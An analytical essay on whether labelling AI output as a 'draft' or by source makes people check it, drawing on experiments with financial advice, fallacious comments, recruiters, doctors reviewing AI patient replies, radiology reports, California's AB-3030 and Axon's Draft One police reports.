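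They wrote advice for eight personal finance problems in three styles. The AI version was neutral and analytical, the version modelled on a certified financial planner was structured around principles, and the version modelled on an online forum was informal and drew on experience. All three gave the same facts, figures and recommendation. One group saw the advice with correct labels, another with no labels, and a third with incorrect labels. Each person rated four pieces of advice on ten seven-point scales.

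The style mattered more than the label. People rated expert-style advice above AI-style advice on nine of the ten scales overall, and on eight of the ten when there were no labels at all. Correct labels added little. (The researchers started from AI-generated advice and then wrote the expert and forum versions by hand, so part of this advantage may reflect careful human rewriting.)

People rated AI-style advice a little over 0.4 standard deviations higher, both for overall quality and for how well it suited the situation, when it was wrongly labelled as coming from an expert or a forum. The expert label produced the clearest gains. Relabelling had less effect on ratings of expert-style advice.

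*Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), by the same three researchers, appears to analyse the same 285 people, so it is not independent confirmation. It finds that an expert label mainly raised ratings of how knowledgeable the source was. The advice style, the label and the type of decision together explained only about 10 to 15% of the variation in people's ratings of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. Adding people's judgments of the message, its risks and its source raised this to 69 to 83%. The same people gave these judgments and the ratings in one sitting, and someone who likes a piece of advice will tend to rate it well on everything, so the higher figures are weak evidence of what causes trust.

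Kapadia and colleagues also found that people distinguished the styles more when all the advice carried an AI label than when it all carried an expert label. They suggest that an AI label may make readers more vigilant and an expert label more deferential. This would matter a great deal if it also applied to errors, but the study couldn't test that because the advice was equally sound in every version. The comparison also rests on only a few of the ten scales, and people rated the advice and said whether they would follow it without having to make a financial decision.

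In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether a label makes people less likely to notice mistakes. They gave 505 Americans an introduction to logical fallacies, then showed them 32 comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. One comment argued that since fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, people should stick to the tradition. Depending on the group, the comments had no source label or one of four labels: human, AI, human with AI assistance, or AI with human assistance. People using AI assistance had actually written all of them.

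Participants rated how logically accurate each comment was on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the averages for the comments with fallacies:

| Source label | Rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The labels made no real difference to the ratings of sound comments, which averaged about 3.84. Without a label, people rated sound comments about 1.4 points above fallacious ones, but under the human label the gap was only about half a point. The human label seems to have made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad, which in signal detection terms is a loss of sensitivity. The hypothetical draft label discussed earlier had a different effect, making readers object more often to everything.

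People who saw the two labels that put the human first also finished sooner, averaging about 25 minutes compared with 28 for the others, and were just as confident. The time difference is the only behaviour the study recorded, and it fits the idea that a human label leads people to read less carefully. The other evidence is ratings, though these could be judged as better or worse.

Readers were almost as critical with the AI label as with no label, and less critical with the human label, so it is misleading to describe the result as suspicion of AI. The result is also somewhat strange, because most people would presumably assume that a person wrote an unlabelled news comment, and the human label should then make little difference. Perhaps people in 2026 no longer assume this, or perhaps readers took a prominent human label as a recommendation. The study doesn't show which explanation, if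 either, is right, and a replication would be useful.

Participants took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas that an AI had polished, and "AI with human assistance" to mean an AI's ideas that a person had refined. So a manager who receives the supplier memo from a colleague who "used AI to help write it" may treat the 4% figure as the colleague's own finding, even if the colleague never opened the delivery log.

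### Why an AI label can lower trust and leave behaviour unchanged

Algorithm aversion, the preference for human judgment over an algorithm's, suggests that an AI label would increase checking. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that earlier research found this aversion most often when people had an algorithm's past mistakes in mind and when the task was subjective. The paper's own experiment shows that the effects of this aversion can be limited.

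In mid-2024, 3,861 people in a nationally representative British sample saw a news article about universal basic income. For about half of them, the article ended with a line stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and made people less interested in learning about the policy. It had no detectable effect on whether they supported the policy.

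In another experiment, described in Hedrih (2026), *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*, over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, some labelled as written by an AI and others as written by a human expert. Most participants believed the labels. The messages moved participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not change this effect.

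Both experiments measured opinions, which might survive a loss of trust because readers can judge for themselves whether an argument for basic income is convincing, largely regardless of who wrote it. They usually can't judge whether a statistic in the article is right without looking it up, so an AI label is more relevant to the statistic. The supplier memo contains both arguments and statistics, so an AI label could make the manager doubt the 4% figure while she still finds the case for renewal persuasive.

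Stated trust and actual reliance can also differ, as they did in the life-support simulator. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both, though in different groups of people. Their first study, which measured only beliefs and attitudes, randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video explained how the models generate text, the tool video covered what they are good for, and the companion video described them as social partners with intentions.

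People who saw the companion video were more likely to attribute thoughts, feelings and other mental capacities to the models, but they did not trust the output more. They rated their trust at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 for people who saw the tool video.

Nine months later, the researchers showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, which included a group that saw no video. This time they measured behaviour, by having participants answer eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and a separately chosen half contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the area is closed to diving.

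| Video | Agreed with Theta's answer |
|---|---|
| None | 75.8% |
| Machine | 75.1% |
| Tool | 74.4% |
| Companion | 76.6% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. People agreed with Theta about three quarters of the time regardless of how the video had presented language models.

Lower trust might not change people's behaviour here because there are only two possible answers. Suppose someone who has no idea of the answer thinks Theta is right 80% of the time, and a video lowers that estimate to 65%. Agreeing with Theta is still her better bet. Her behaviour should change only if her estimate drops below 50% or she has an independent reason to prefer the other answer. On a seven-point trust scale, by contrast, she can report even a small change in trust.

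The machine video did change behaviour in one situation, when responses contradicted themselves. Across all participants, agreement fell from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for inconsistent ones. Among people who had watched the machine video, it fell further, from 87% to 57%. The video may have led people to read more carefully, or to take a contradiction more seriously once they had noticed it.

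Rejecting more self-contradicting responses could do little to make people more accurate in this experiment, because those responses were as likely as any other to give the right answer. Participants agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones, so they showed no sign of detecting false answers. To do better, they would have needed to know something about the subject or look it up. In ordinary work, a contradiction is still a useful warning because it gives the reader a reason to check the answer.

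These experiments help explain why source labels have such inconsistent effects. A label can lower ratings without changing a decision when the reader has no better answer available. The measured effect also depends on what the label is compared with. An AI label looks like a penalty compared with a human or expert label, but it may change nothing compared with no label, as happened with the news comments. People also seem to have specific beliefs about what AI does well, so a teacher could think poorly of AI grading and still hesitate to overrule a strict mark that seems to come from applying a rule.

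### What happens when people know how accurate the AI is

People can also rely on a source they don't fully trust because checking takes effort. In an influential experiment that predates the current generation of chatbots, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job (*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, working paper, 2022). The applications drew on real people's records in an international skills survey that included a maths test. Dell'Acqua asked the recruiters to judge candidates on maths ability alone, so he could score every decision.

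Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from one of three AI systems and knew the quality of their system. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a look back at the study, the systems were about 99%, 85% and 75% accurate. Recruiters with the 75% system made more accurate decisions than those with the 85% system. They also spent longer on each application and were less likely to accept the AI's choice automatically. These effects came from the more experienced recruiters.

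This experiment measured behaviour and had an answer key, which makes it stronger than most of the labelling studies. Dell’Acqua also offers a small mathematical model of why a better AI could lead to worse decisions. In the model, a candidate is either good or bad, and the AI gives a score *s* between 0 and 1. The recruiter can act on the score, or pay an effort cost *C* to study the application and learn the truth. If *p* is the share of candidates who are good and *a* is the AI's precision, the probability that this candidate is good is

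P = s^(a−1) · p / [s^(a−1) · p + (1 − s)^(a−1) · (1 − p)]

Studying the application is worth the effort only when P is between C and 1 − C. Outside that range, the recruiter is already confident enough to act on the score.

For example, suppose half the candidates are good, a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and studying an application costs 0.2. The AI gives a candidate a score of 0.7. If its precision is 2, P is 0.70, so the recruiter studies the application and gets the decision right. If its precision is 3, the same score gives a P of about 0.84. The recruiter now hires the candidate without looking and is wrong about 16% of the time. The AI has improved and the decision has become less reliable. (If the AI improves much further, the errors disappear again, because its own recommendations are almost always right.)

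The recruiter in this example is acting rationally, because acting on the score is worth 0.84 to her, while studying the application is worth 1 minus the effort, or 0.80. But her employer might care far more about the wrong hires than about her saved effort. This is a different problem from overrating the AI, and better information about the AI's accuracy would not solve it.

In this model, a recruiter who underestimates the AI will study more applications, so algorithm aversion can have a useful side effect. But the experiment doesn't show that a modest label, such as "draft", would keep people alert by making good AI output seem less reliable. The recruiters who were told that their AI was weaker really did have a weaker AI, and HBS AI Institute describes them as learning its weaknesses and compensating for them. People warned about a good system wouldn't have those mistakes to learn from.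 If every memo arrived marked "draft" and the manager's first fifty checks of the delivery log found nothing wrong, she would probably stop opening it.

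## Doctors correcting AI drafts of messages, notes and reports

Many doctors now work with AI text that their software labels a draft, including replies to patients' messages, notes of consultations and reports on scans. A clinician is supposed to approve the text before it goes out or enters the patient's record, and one who stops checking it risks a patient's health.

UC San Diego Health was among the first hospital systems to build AI replies into its medical records software, made by Epic. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*. When a patient sends a question through an online portal, a language model writes a reply, usually within a minute. The physician sees this reply with the patient's message and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The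 first button opens the AI text, which the physician can edit heavily, lightly or not at all.

This labels the text as a draft about as clearly as possible for the doctor, but the patient sees a different label. By default, the message ended with a line stating that part of it was generated automatically and "was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. In one of the published examples, the draft already contained that line before any physician had worked on it. Unless the doctor deleted the line, a reply sent unedited would carry the same assurance as one the doctor had mostly rewritten.

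### Twenty doctors and four errors

Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check such drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each worked through 18 patient messages with AI-generated replies, and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the replies contained errors planted on purpose.

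Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four AI drafts. One misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth told a parent about stomach viruses when the child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can be fatal without prompt treatment.

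On average, the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the errors. At least 13 of them missed any given error. Only five noticed the child's ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Seven to nine of the doctors (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per message must have edited the draft but left the error in. A hospital that measured review by counting edits would have recorded those doctors as careful reviewers.

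The errors differ in what a doctor needs to catch them. Catching the one in the vaccination advice takes up-to-date knowledge that isn't in the message. For the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, the patient's message contained the warning signs, but the doctor had to work out what they meant. A doctor writing from scratch has to ask what is wrong with the child, while one with a draft can ask only whether the reply sounds reasonable, as advice about a stomach virus does. Missing the misspelled medication is more surprising, because research on proofreading suggests that spelling mistakes are easier to catch. Perhaps drug names look unfamiliar enough that a wrong letter doesn't stand out, even to people who prescribe them.

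Afterwards, 75% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were safe to use, 70% that they were accurate and 90% that they were trustworthy. A doctor who misses an error doesn't see that the draft is unsafe, so these ratings are unsurprising, though they look alarming next to the results. Clinicians' satisfaction with a drafting tool is therefore poor evidence that it is safe.

The simulation shows that doctors can miss errors even when a reply is labeled a draft and they are explicitly asked to review and edit it. It can't show how many errors the word "draft" prevented, because every doctor was correcting drafts. It also had no group answering the same messages without AI, and some doctors in such a group might have missed the ketoacidosis too. The main figures don't include a false alarm rate for the other 14 replies.

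The simulation may overstate how often doctors miss errors, since they may have taken less care knowing that no real child would suffer. But more than one draft in five contained a serious error, which is probably more than doctors meet in practice, so it may also understate the problem. In a 2024 oncology simulation covered by a later review, about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors' vigilance declined because most of the drafts were fine, and if so, rarer errors would be even easier to miss.

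### Doctors ignore most drafts

In field studies, clinicians leave most AI replies unused, which seems at first to point the other way. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed software logs for 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. The professionals used 19.4% of the drafts. This figure presumably counts only messages that someone answered, because the system wrote drafts for every message and 80% of messages got no reply. Usage rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the AI.

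*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists other live trials with similar rates, in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the trial with the 17.5% rate, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If both percentages are shares of the same total, about one in seven of the drafts they used went out nearly as the AI wrote it. In the simulation, more than a third of doctors sent each flawed draft unedited. The difference suggests that doctors edit more when the patients are real, but it doesn't show whether they catch more errors.

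Clinicians' reasons for rejecting drafts often have little to do with accuracy. Some San Diego physicians found the tone "overly nice" or thought the drafts pushed patients towards appointments. In New York, physicians preferred shorter drafts, while clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones. But accuracy also matters. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 real patient conversations in which AI replies often contained irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and frequently were too long and skipped follow-up questions.

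Doctors can ignore most AI drafts and still miss errors in the ones they use, because choosing a draft and checking it are separate steps. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 replies, 50 of which contain a serious error, and doctors use 200 of them, chosen for tone and length. If tone and length are unrelated to accuracy, the drafts they use are as likely to be wrong as the ones they ignore. Ignoring 800 drafts then keeps about 40 errors from reaching patients, but about ten of the 200 they use also contain an error, and doctors who miss two thirds of errors will send about seven of those.

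Real doctors presumably also discard some drafts because they notice a mistake. The drafts they keep would then contain fewer errors, but the remaining errors would tend to be hard to notice. The doctors in the simulation were there to review and edit the drafts, so their results mostly reflect how doctors check drafts. Usage rates in New York and elsewhere mostly reflect whether doctors choose to use a draft at all.

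The San Diego study gives some idea of how long the choice takes. Tai-Seale and colleagues examined 10,679 replies, comparing 52 physicians who volunteered for the drafts and received them from randomly staggered dates with 70 colleagues who did not take part. With drafts available, physicians spent an estimated 21.8% longer reading before they began a reply, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 41%. Their writing time did not change reliably, and their replies were 17.9% longer.

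Physicians who got drafts first spent only slightly longer reading, with the median rising from 26 seconds to 31. One of the published drafts is 103 words long, which would take most people around 25 seconds to read properly. Five extra seconds is about enough to glance at a draft and decide whether to use it. Some messages had no draft, which lowers the average. Reading time was also counted only until the physician clicked a reply button, so careful reading could have happened later. But writing took no longer than before, so if physicians were reading drafts closely at that stage, they were making up the time elsewhere.

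The published examples show that some physicians corrected the drafts well. One draft told a patient with elbow pain that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first. In another, the AI offered to write a prescription for a higher dose. The physician kept the friendly remarks about the holiday weekend but replaced the offer with a question about side effects. The three published examples were chosen from thousands of replies, so they don't show how common such good review is.

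### Notes of consultations

An AI scribe listens to a consultation, transcribes it and summarises it as a clinical note for the doctor to approve. *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 UK GPs (family doctors) in August 2025 and found 141 who used one. Doctors mostly discard the portal drafts, but the scribes' notes seem to be useful, since 80% of users said they spent less time on documentation.

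About 44% of the users said they found errors in 10 to 30% of their notes. While 41% said they corrected nearly all of their notes, 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. Most considered the errors minor or moderate, but 14% described them as significant to critical. Few were very worried about legal risk, even though UK doctors remain responsible for the content of the record.

Blease and colleagues suggest that GPs treat the output as a draft that needs verification, and that they save time because editing a summary is quicker than writing one. This is plausible. The most common workload among these users was 26 to 30 patients a day, so a GP who finds errors in 10 to 30% of notes would see roughly three to nine faulty ones daily if the scribe covers every consultation. Errors that frequent should keep GPs checking, just as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study kept checking when they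 were given a weaker AI.

But a survey can count only the errors that doctors noticed. Suppose an AI makes mistakes in 30% of the notes it drafts for each of two doctors. If one doctor catches all of them and the other catches a third, they will report error rates of 30% and 10%, and the AI will look more accurate in the hands of the less careful doctor. The survey also relied on people who chose to respond, and early users of a new tool may be more forgiving of it.

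One GP in the survey complained that the AI "makes every consult look the same", which made reviewing the notes less meaningful. A doctor's own hurried note might be thin where the consultation was confusing, which is useful for the next reader to know, but AI polish tends to make a note read equally well throughout.

The best figure in favour of human review is for an older kind of draft, notes produced by speech recognition. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often makes errors that a reader can spot. In one test with orthodontic records, software changed an instruction to wear a device for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes, which should look obviously wrong to any orthodontist.

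Summaries written by language models read more smoothly, and their most common fault is leaving things out. O'Kane and colleagues report invented content in 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes, and omissions affecting 3.45% of the sentences in transcripts. About 44% of the inventions and 17% of the omissions were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, which is about six serious inventions per 1,000 note sentences and six serious omissions per 1,000 transcript sentences. Serious omissions probably outnumber serious inventions, because a consultation contains many more spoken sentences than its note contains written ones.

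Omissions are also harder to catch, as with the baking powder in the cooking video, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. However, O'Kane and colleagues also cite a direct comparison in which the AI omitted less than clinicians did, but invented more and added more irrelevant detail.

Even an attentive doctor may have trouble checking a note if no record of the consultation remains. Some AI scribes keep the recording or transcript and others delete it. O'Kane and colleagues say automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. Deletion protects privacy, but it leaves the doctor with only memory to check against. A doctor who reviews all the day's notes in the evening may be unable to tell a correct note from a wrong one, however clearly the software labels it a draft.

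### Reports on scans

Radiologists can check a draft report against the medical images it describes, and senior radiologists are already used to correcting reports drafted by trainees. Calling AI output a draft should therefore be more likely to get doctors to check it in radiology than in other areas of medicine.

An early pilot gave some support to this idea. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, had one qualified radiologist and two trainees report on 20 chest CT scans. For some scans they edited a simulated AI draft, and for others a standard template describing a normal chest. The researchers had used GPT-4 to insert one to three errors in half of the AI drafts. Reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors with the AI drafts and 0.38 with the template, and the AI drafts cut the median reporting time from 573 seconds to 435.

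With 30 reports in one group and 29 in the other, those averages amount to about eight errors against eleven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also between two kinds of ready-made text. A template describing normal findings is wrong for every patient with an abnormality, and radiologists know this, so they expect to change it.

Still, the readers seem to have caught a fair number of the planted errors. Roughly 15 of the 30 drafts they edited must have contained at least one, but only about eight significant errors of any kind remained after editing. Some of the planted errors may have been trivial, and the software highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, which would have drawn attention to false findings but not to missed ones. The readers also typically spent over seven minutes on each AI-drafted report, while the San Diego physicians spent about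 half a minute reading a message and another minute replying.

Newer studies are much larger but don't plant errors. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists at a 12-hospital American health system wrote from AI drafts during normal care, and compares them with the same number of earlier reports by the same radiologists. Average reporting time fell from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had involved AI, and found no difference in clinical accuracy.

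This is the most reassuring result in medicine so far, because it comes from real patients and measures the finished report. The radiologists edited the drafts, typically making about 31 word changes for every 100 words the AI wrote for chest X-rays and 63 for other body parts. The AI was fallible, as a warning system based on its reports failed to flag nine of 33 unexpected collapsed lungs that needed urgent attention.

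The evidence has gaps, though. The radiologists could choose when to use a draft, and may have avoided drafts for difficult images. The number of later corrections to signed reports was almost identical (17 with AI and 16 without), but these cover only the mistakes somebody noticed. The raters agreed with one another only moderately, which makes small differences in accuracy hard to see. Nobody counted the errors in the drafts, so we don't know what share of them the radiologists caught.

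Editing also seems to have improved the drafts in a study at three Chinese hospitals. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two junior radiologists report on each of 296 patients, one starting from an AI draft and the other working alone. Reports that began as AI drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 against 4.12) and took 18% less time. In 30% of cases, at least three of the expert evaluators preferred the AI's unedited report to the junior radiologist's. That share rose to 54% after another junior radiologist had edited the AI's report. A senior radiologist then revised and approved the reports before anyone used them, so patients did not depend on the juniors' checking alone.

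People may check less as they get used to a tool. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays with AI reports. During the experiment, their reading time fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3, and the share of AI reports they approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have learned to stop making pointless edits, or they may have been letting more errors through. The researchers said that the change did not necessarily affect accuracy, and that studies in real clinics would be needed to find out what longer exposure does.

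Radiologists can have the image on screen and still not look at it properly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. The study used AI prompts rather than drafted reports, so the size of the drop may not carry over, but a draft that omits a tumour gives the radiologist the same false reassurance.

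Larger experiments with planted errors would help to settle this, but they are hard to find. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026. Only 15 involved clinicians working from AI drafts. The reviewers judged none of the 101 to be at low risk of bias and rated the certainty of the evidence on safety as very low. The time savings are also inconsistent. In one experiment, radiologists took 18 seconds to edit an AI-written summary of findings, against 12 seconds in the comparison without AI.

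Research on newer systems has not yet filled the gap. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) presents an AI system that drafts CT reports for radiologists to copy and edit. The radiologists said that it cut their reporting time from about 26 minutes to 13, and that they had missed nothing in their own reading of the scans. Their claim to have missed nothing has the same weakness as the GPs' error counts. The paper notes that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

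### California's exemption for reviewed messages

California law distinguishes between reviewed and unreviewed AI text. State of California's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics and hospitals that use generative AI for messages about a patient's health to state that AI generated the message. The notice must appear prominently at the beginning of a letter or email and throughout an online chat. The message must also explain how to reach a human. The law does not cover administrative messages, such as appointment reminders.

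None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exemption while the bill was under discussion, according to a summary by the Medical Board of California (2024). The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to *State Member Board Briefs* (2025). The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) still described the law's disclosure rules as current in August 2026.

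The exemption makes sense because a doctor who has read a message and agrees with it has adopted it as their own, and patients don't expect a notice when a doctor starts from a template or a nurse's draft. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read each message. But the law does not define "read and reviewed". It doesn't require a minimum review time, any edits or a record of the review.

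The doctors in Biro's study read and reviewed their drafts in the ordinary sense, and most still sent the reply about the stomach virus. A real message like that would appear to qualify for the exemption, so the parent would receive wrong advice under the doctor's name, with no notice that an AI had written it and no prompt to be sceptical. San Diego's default line goes further than the law requires by disclosing the AI's involvement even when a physician has reviewed the message, but it also states that the message was edited, which may not be true.

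Clinics have a mild incentive to rely on the exemption. In an experiment with 1,455 members of a patient advisory group, included in Hu and colleagues' review, people were slightly less satisfied with a reply when told that AI was involved. To avoid the notice, a clinic needs a clinician to look at each message, but a quick look may be enough.

Another California bill, AB 1979, addresses the quality of the review more directly. As amended in July 2026, it would make health facilities take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent judgment when an AI system informs a patient's care. The bill's author cites a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased AI assisted them. The Medical Board took a neutral position, and many hospital and technology groups opposed the bill or asked for changes. "Reasonable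 steps" is also vague, but the bill would put some of the responsibility on the employer, who decides how many messages a doctor must handle in an hour.

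## Police officers signing AI-drafted reports

Police officers can often check an AI-drafted report against a recording, while doctors who approve AI notes may have only their memory. In April 2024 Axon, the American company that makes the Taser and leads the market for police body cameras, released Draft One, which writes police reports from body-camera audio. Prosecutors use police reports to decide whether to charge someone, and judges use them to decide whether to hold a suspect. Axon presents the output as a draft in the product's name, instructions and software, so Draft One is a good case for studying what strong draft framing achieves.

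### From body camera to signed report

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes how officers generate a draft. When an officer stops recording, the footage uploads automatically and the software transcribes the audio. Five minutes later the officer can request a draft. They choose which recordings to use and enter the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether they arrested anyone. They also pick a length, from about 200 words up to 800, and can dictate or type extra details.

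A language model then turns the transcript and any extra details into a narrative. This took eight seconds for an Oklahoma City sergeant who would normally have spent another 30 to 45 minutes writing, according to Fortune (2024). The officer previews the draft, then clicks "Insert" to start editing it or "Discard" if fixing it would take longer than writing the report from scratch.

The model works from sound, so a draft can't mention a broken window or a suspect's shaking hands unless somebody spoke about them. When the recording lacks a detail the narrative needs, the model sometimes leaves a bracketed placeholder beginning with "INSERT", and the officer can't submit the report while the placeholder remains.

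Departments can turn on two further checks. One inserts obvious errors in the text, such as a sentence about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and prevents the officer from submitting the report until they are removed. The other requires the officer to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. A milder version only recommends the changes and lets the officer submit without making them.

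Finally, the officer types their name under a statement. In the default wording, they acknowledge using Draft One and state that they have reviewed the report in detail, made any necessary edits and believe it accurately represents their recollection. They also say they are willing to testify to its accuracy.

### What each step shows about reading

To fill in a placeholder properly, an officer has to read the sentence around it and remember the scene, so doing it is some evidence that the officer read that sentence. But the software also accepts the report if the officer just deletes the placeholder. Placeholders also mark only the gaps that the model detected, and false statements elsewhere in the draft are not bracketed.

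Removing the squirrels shows that the officer at least skimmed the text, but spotting them takes no knowledge of the case. Some of Draft One's real errors are just as easy to spot. In Heber City, Utah, the software picked up the sound of a Disney film playing in the background and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. The officer editing the report caught the error, according to Sims in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated an officer*.

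Other errors are much more plausible, and an officer could sign a report containing them even after removing the obvious ones. Criminal Legal News reports that prosecutors in King County, Washington, found that Draft One had placed an officer at a crime scene where the officer had not been. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn’t save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes an Australian test in which the tool wrote that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman had said that there were no threats.

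The audit entries that Axon lists cover requests for drafts, signatures and changes to settings, but not how many planted errors an officer missed before first trying to submit a report. Supervisors therefore can't use these entries to tell an officer who found every error unprompted from one who found them only after the software refused the report. If the software recorded the number missed, supervisors could use it to see who isn't reading the drafts.

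The minimum-edit rule is weaker evidence of checking than it sounds. On a 400-word draft, a 10% minimum is 40 words. Deleting words, moving them and replacing placeholders with new text all count towards it, so an officer who types 40 words into the placeholders can meet the requirement without changing anything the AI wrote. Those 40 words may be very useful, since they can describe what the officer saw, but they don't show that the other 360 are right. In Biro's simulation, several doctors edited messages but left the dangerous errors in.

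The rule can also produce false alarms. An officer with an accurate draft may have to reword correct sentences to get past the software, and could introduce a mistake each time.

The signature gives officers a reason to read the draft, because they may have to defend the report in court. But it shows only that somebody typed a name, and officers are signing for what they remember, which can be a poor check on a transcript. The Oklahoma City sergeant called his draft "100% accurate" even though it said another officer had mentioned the colour of the suspects' car, which he did not remember hearing. The AI may well have been right and improved the report, but he would have had to play the recording to confirm the colour.

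*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) makes the same point about transcription tools in British policing, and adds that comparing the text with the audio takes a lot of time.

Draft One makes that comparison easier than most AI tools do, since it displays the footage and the transcript beside the draft. Checking the transcript alone is not enough, because if the software mishears "no threats" as "more threats", the transcript and the draft will contain the same error. Playing the footage would reveal the mistake, but not every user can. When a department creates a new type of user account, its users can read transcripts and generate drafts by default, but they can't view the video unless an administrator changes the setting.

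### What departments did with the settings

In August 2025 the magazine Mother Jones reported how police departments had configured Draft One, based on public records requests. Six of the seven departments that responded had turned off the features that required officers to review drafts. The seventh, in South Jordan, Utah, required a minimum number of changes but let officers bypass the requirement. South Jordan had used the tool for more than 900 reports in about eight months, on matters ranging from welfare checks to kidnapping.

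Nearly all the departments also chose not to block the tool for particular kinds of crime. Axon's default settings disable it for felonies and for incidents that end in an arrest, where an error in the report could do the most harm.

Seven departments are a small sample, and their settings may have changed since. Nobody has compared error rates with the safeguards on and off, so it is unclear how much protection the departments gave up. It may not have been much, since officers can easily satisfy the safeguards without reading carefully. But the decisions show that these departments were content to rely on the word "draft" and a signature.

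A month earlier, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had reported that it was often impossible to tell which parts of a report the officer had written and which the AI had written. Draft One didn't keep its first draft, which disappeared once the officer had pasted the text into another records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors.

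Without the first draft, a department can't measure how much of it officers kept, let alone how many errors they caught. Some departments couldn't tell which reports had involved AI. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, had switched off the line disclosing AI use and told EFF that they couldn't produce a list of those reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each AI-assisted report and found more than 3,000 such reports with a keyword search.

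EFF's finding is now partly out of date. In the guide, Axon describes a feature, planned for release in December 2025, that lets American departments keep the original AI draft. The feature is off by default, which Axon says avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies. Departments that leave it off still have the problem EFF described.

### Axon's case

Axon defends itself by saying that safeguards exist and that police departments should decide how to use them. On its product page, it argues that every jurisdiction needs to define its own policy on police technology, and says that feedback from attorneys helped guide its safeguards. It also notes, as a precedent, that many officers already complete reports by calling a phone line, then sign off on their accuracy before submitting them. The company told reporters that officers must fill in the prompts in a draft and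 sign for its accuracy, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025).

The argument for choice is reasonable for the minimum-edit rule, since a department with good drafts would gain little from making officers rewrite 40% of them. It is less convincing for planted errors, which take only a few seconds to remove. A department might still worry that a planted error, such as a mention of a squirrel, could end up in court. EFF found that Axon had told one Colorado department about a bug that let officers bypass the guardrails on at least three occasions.

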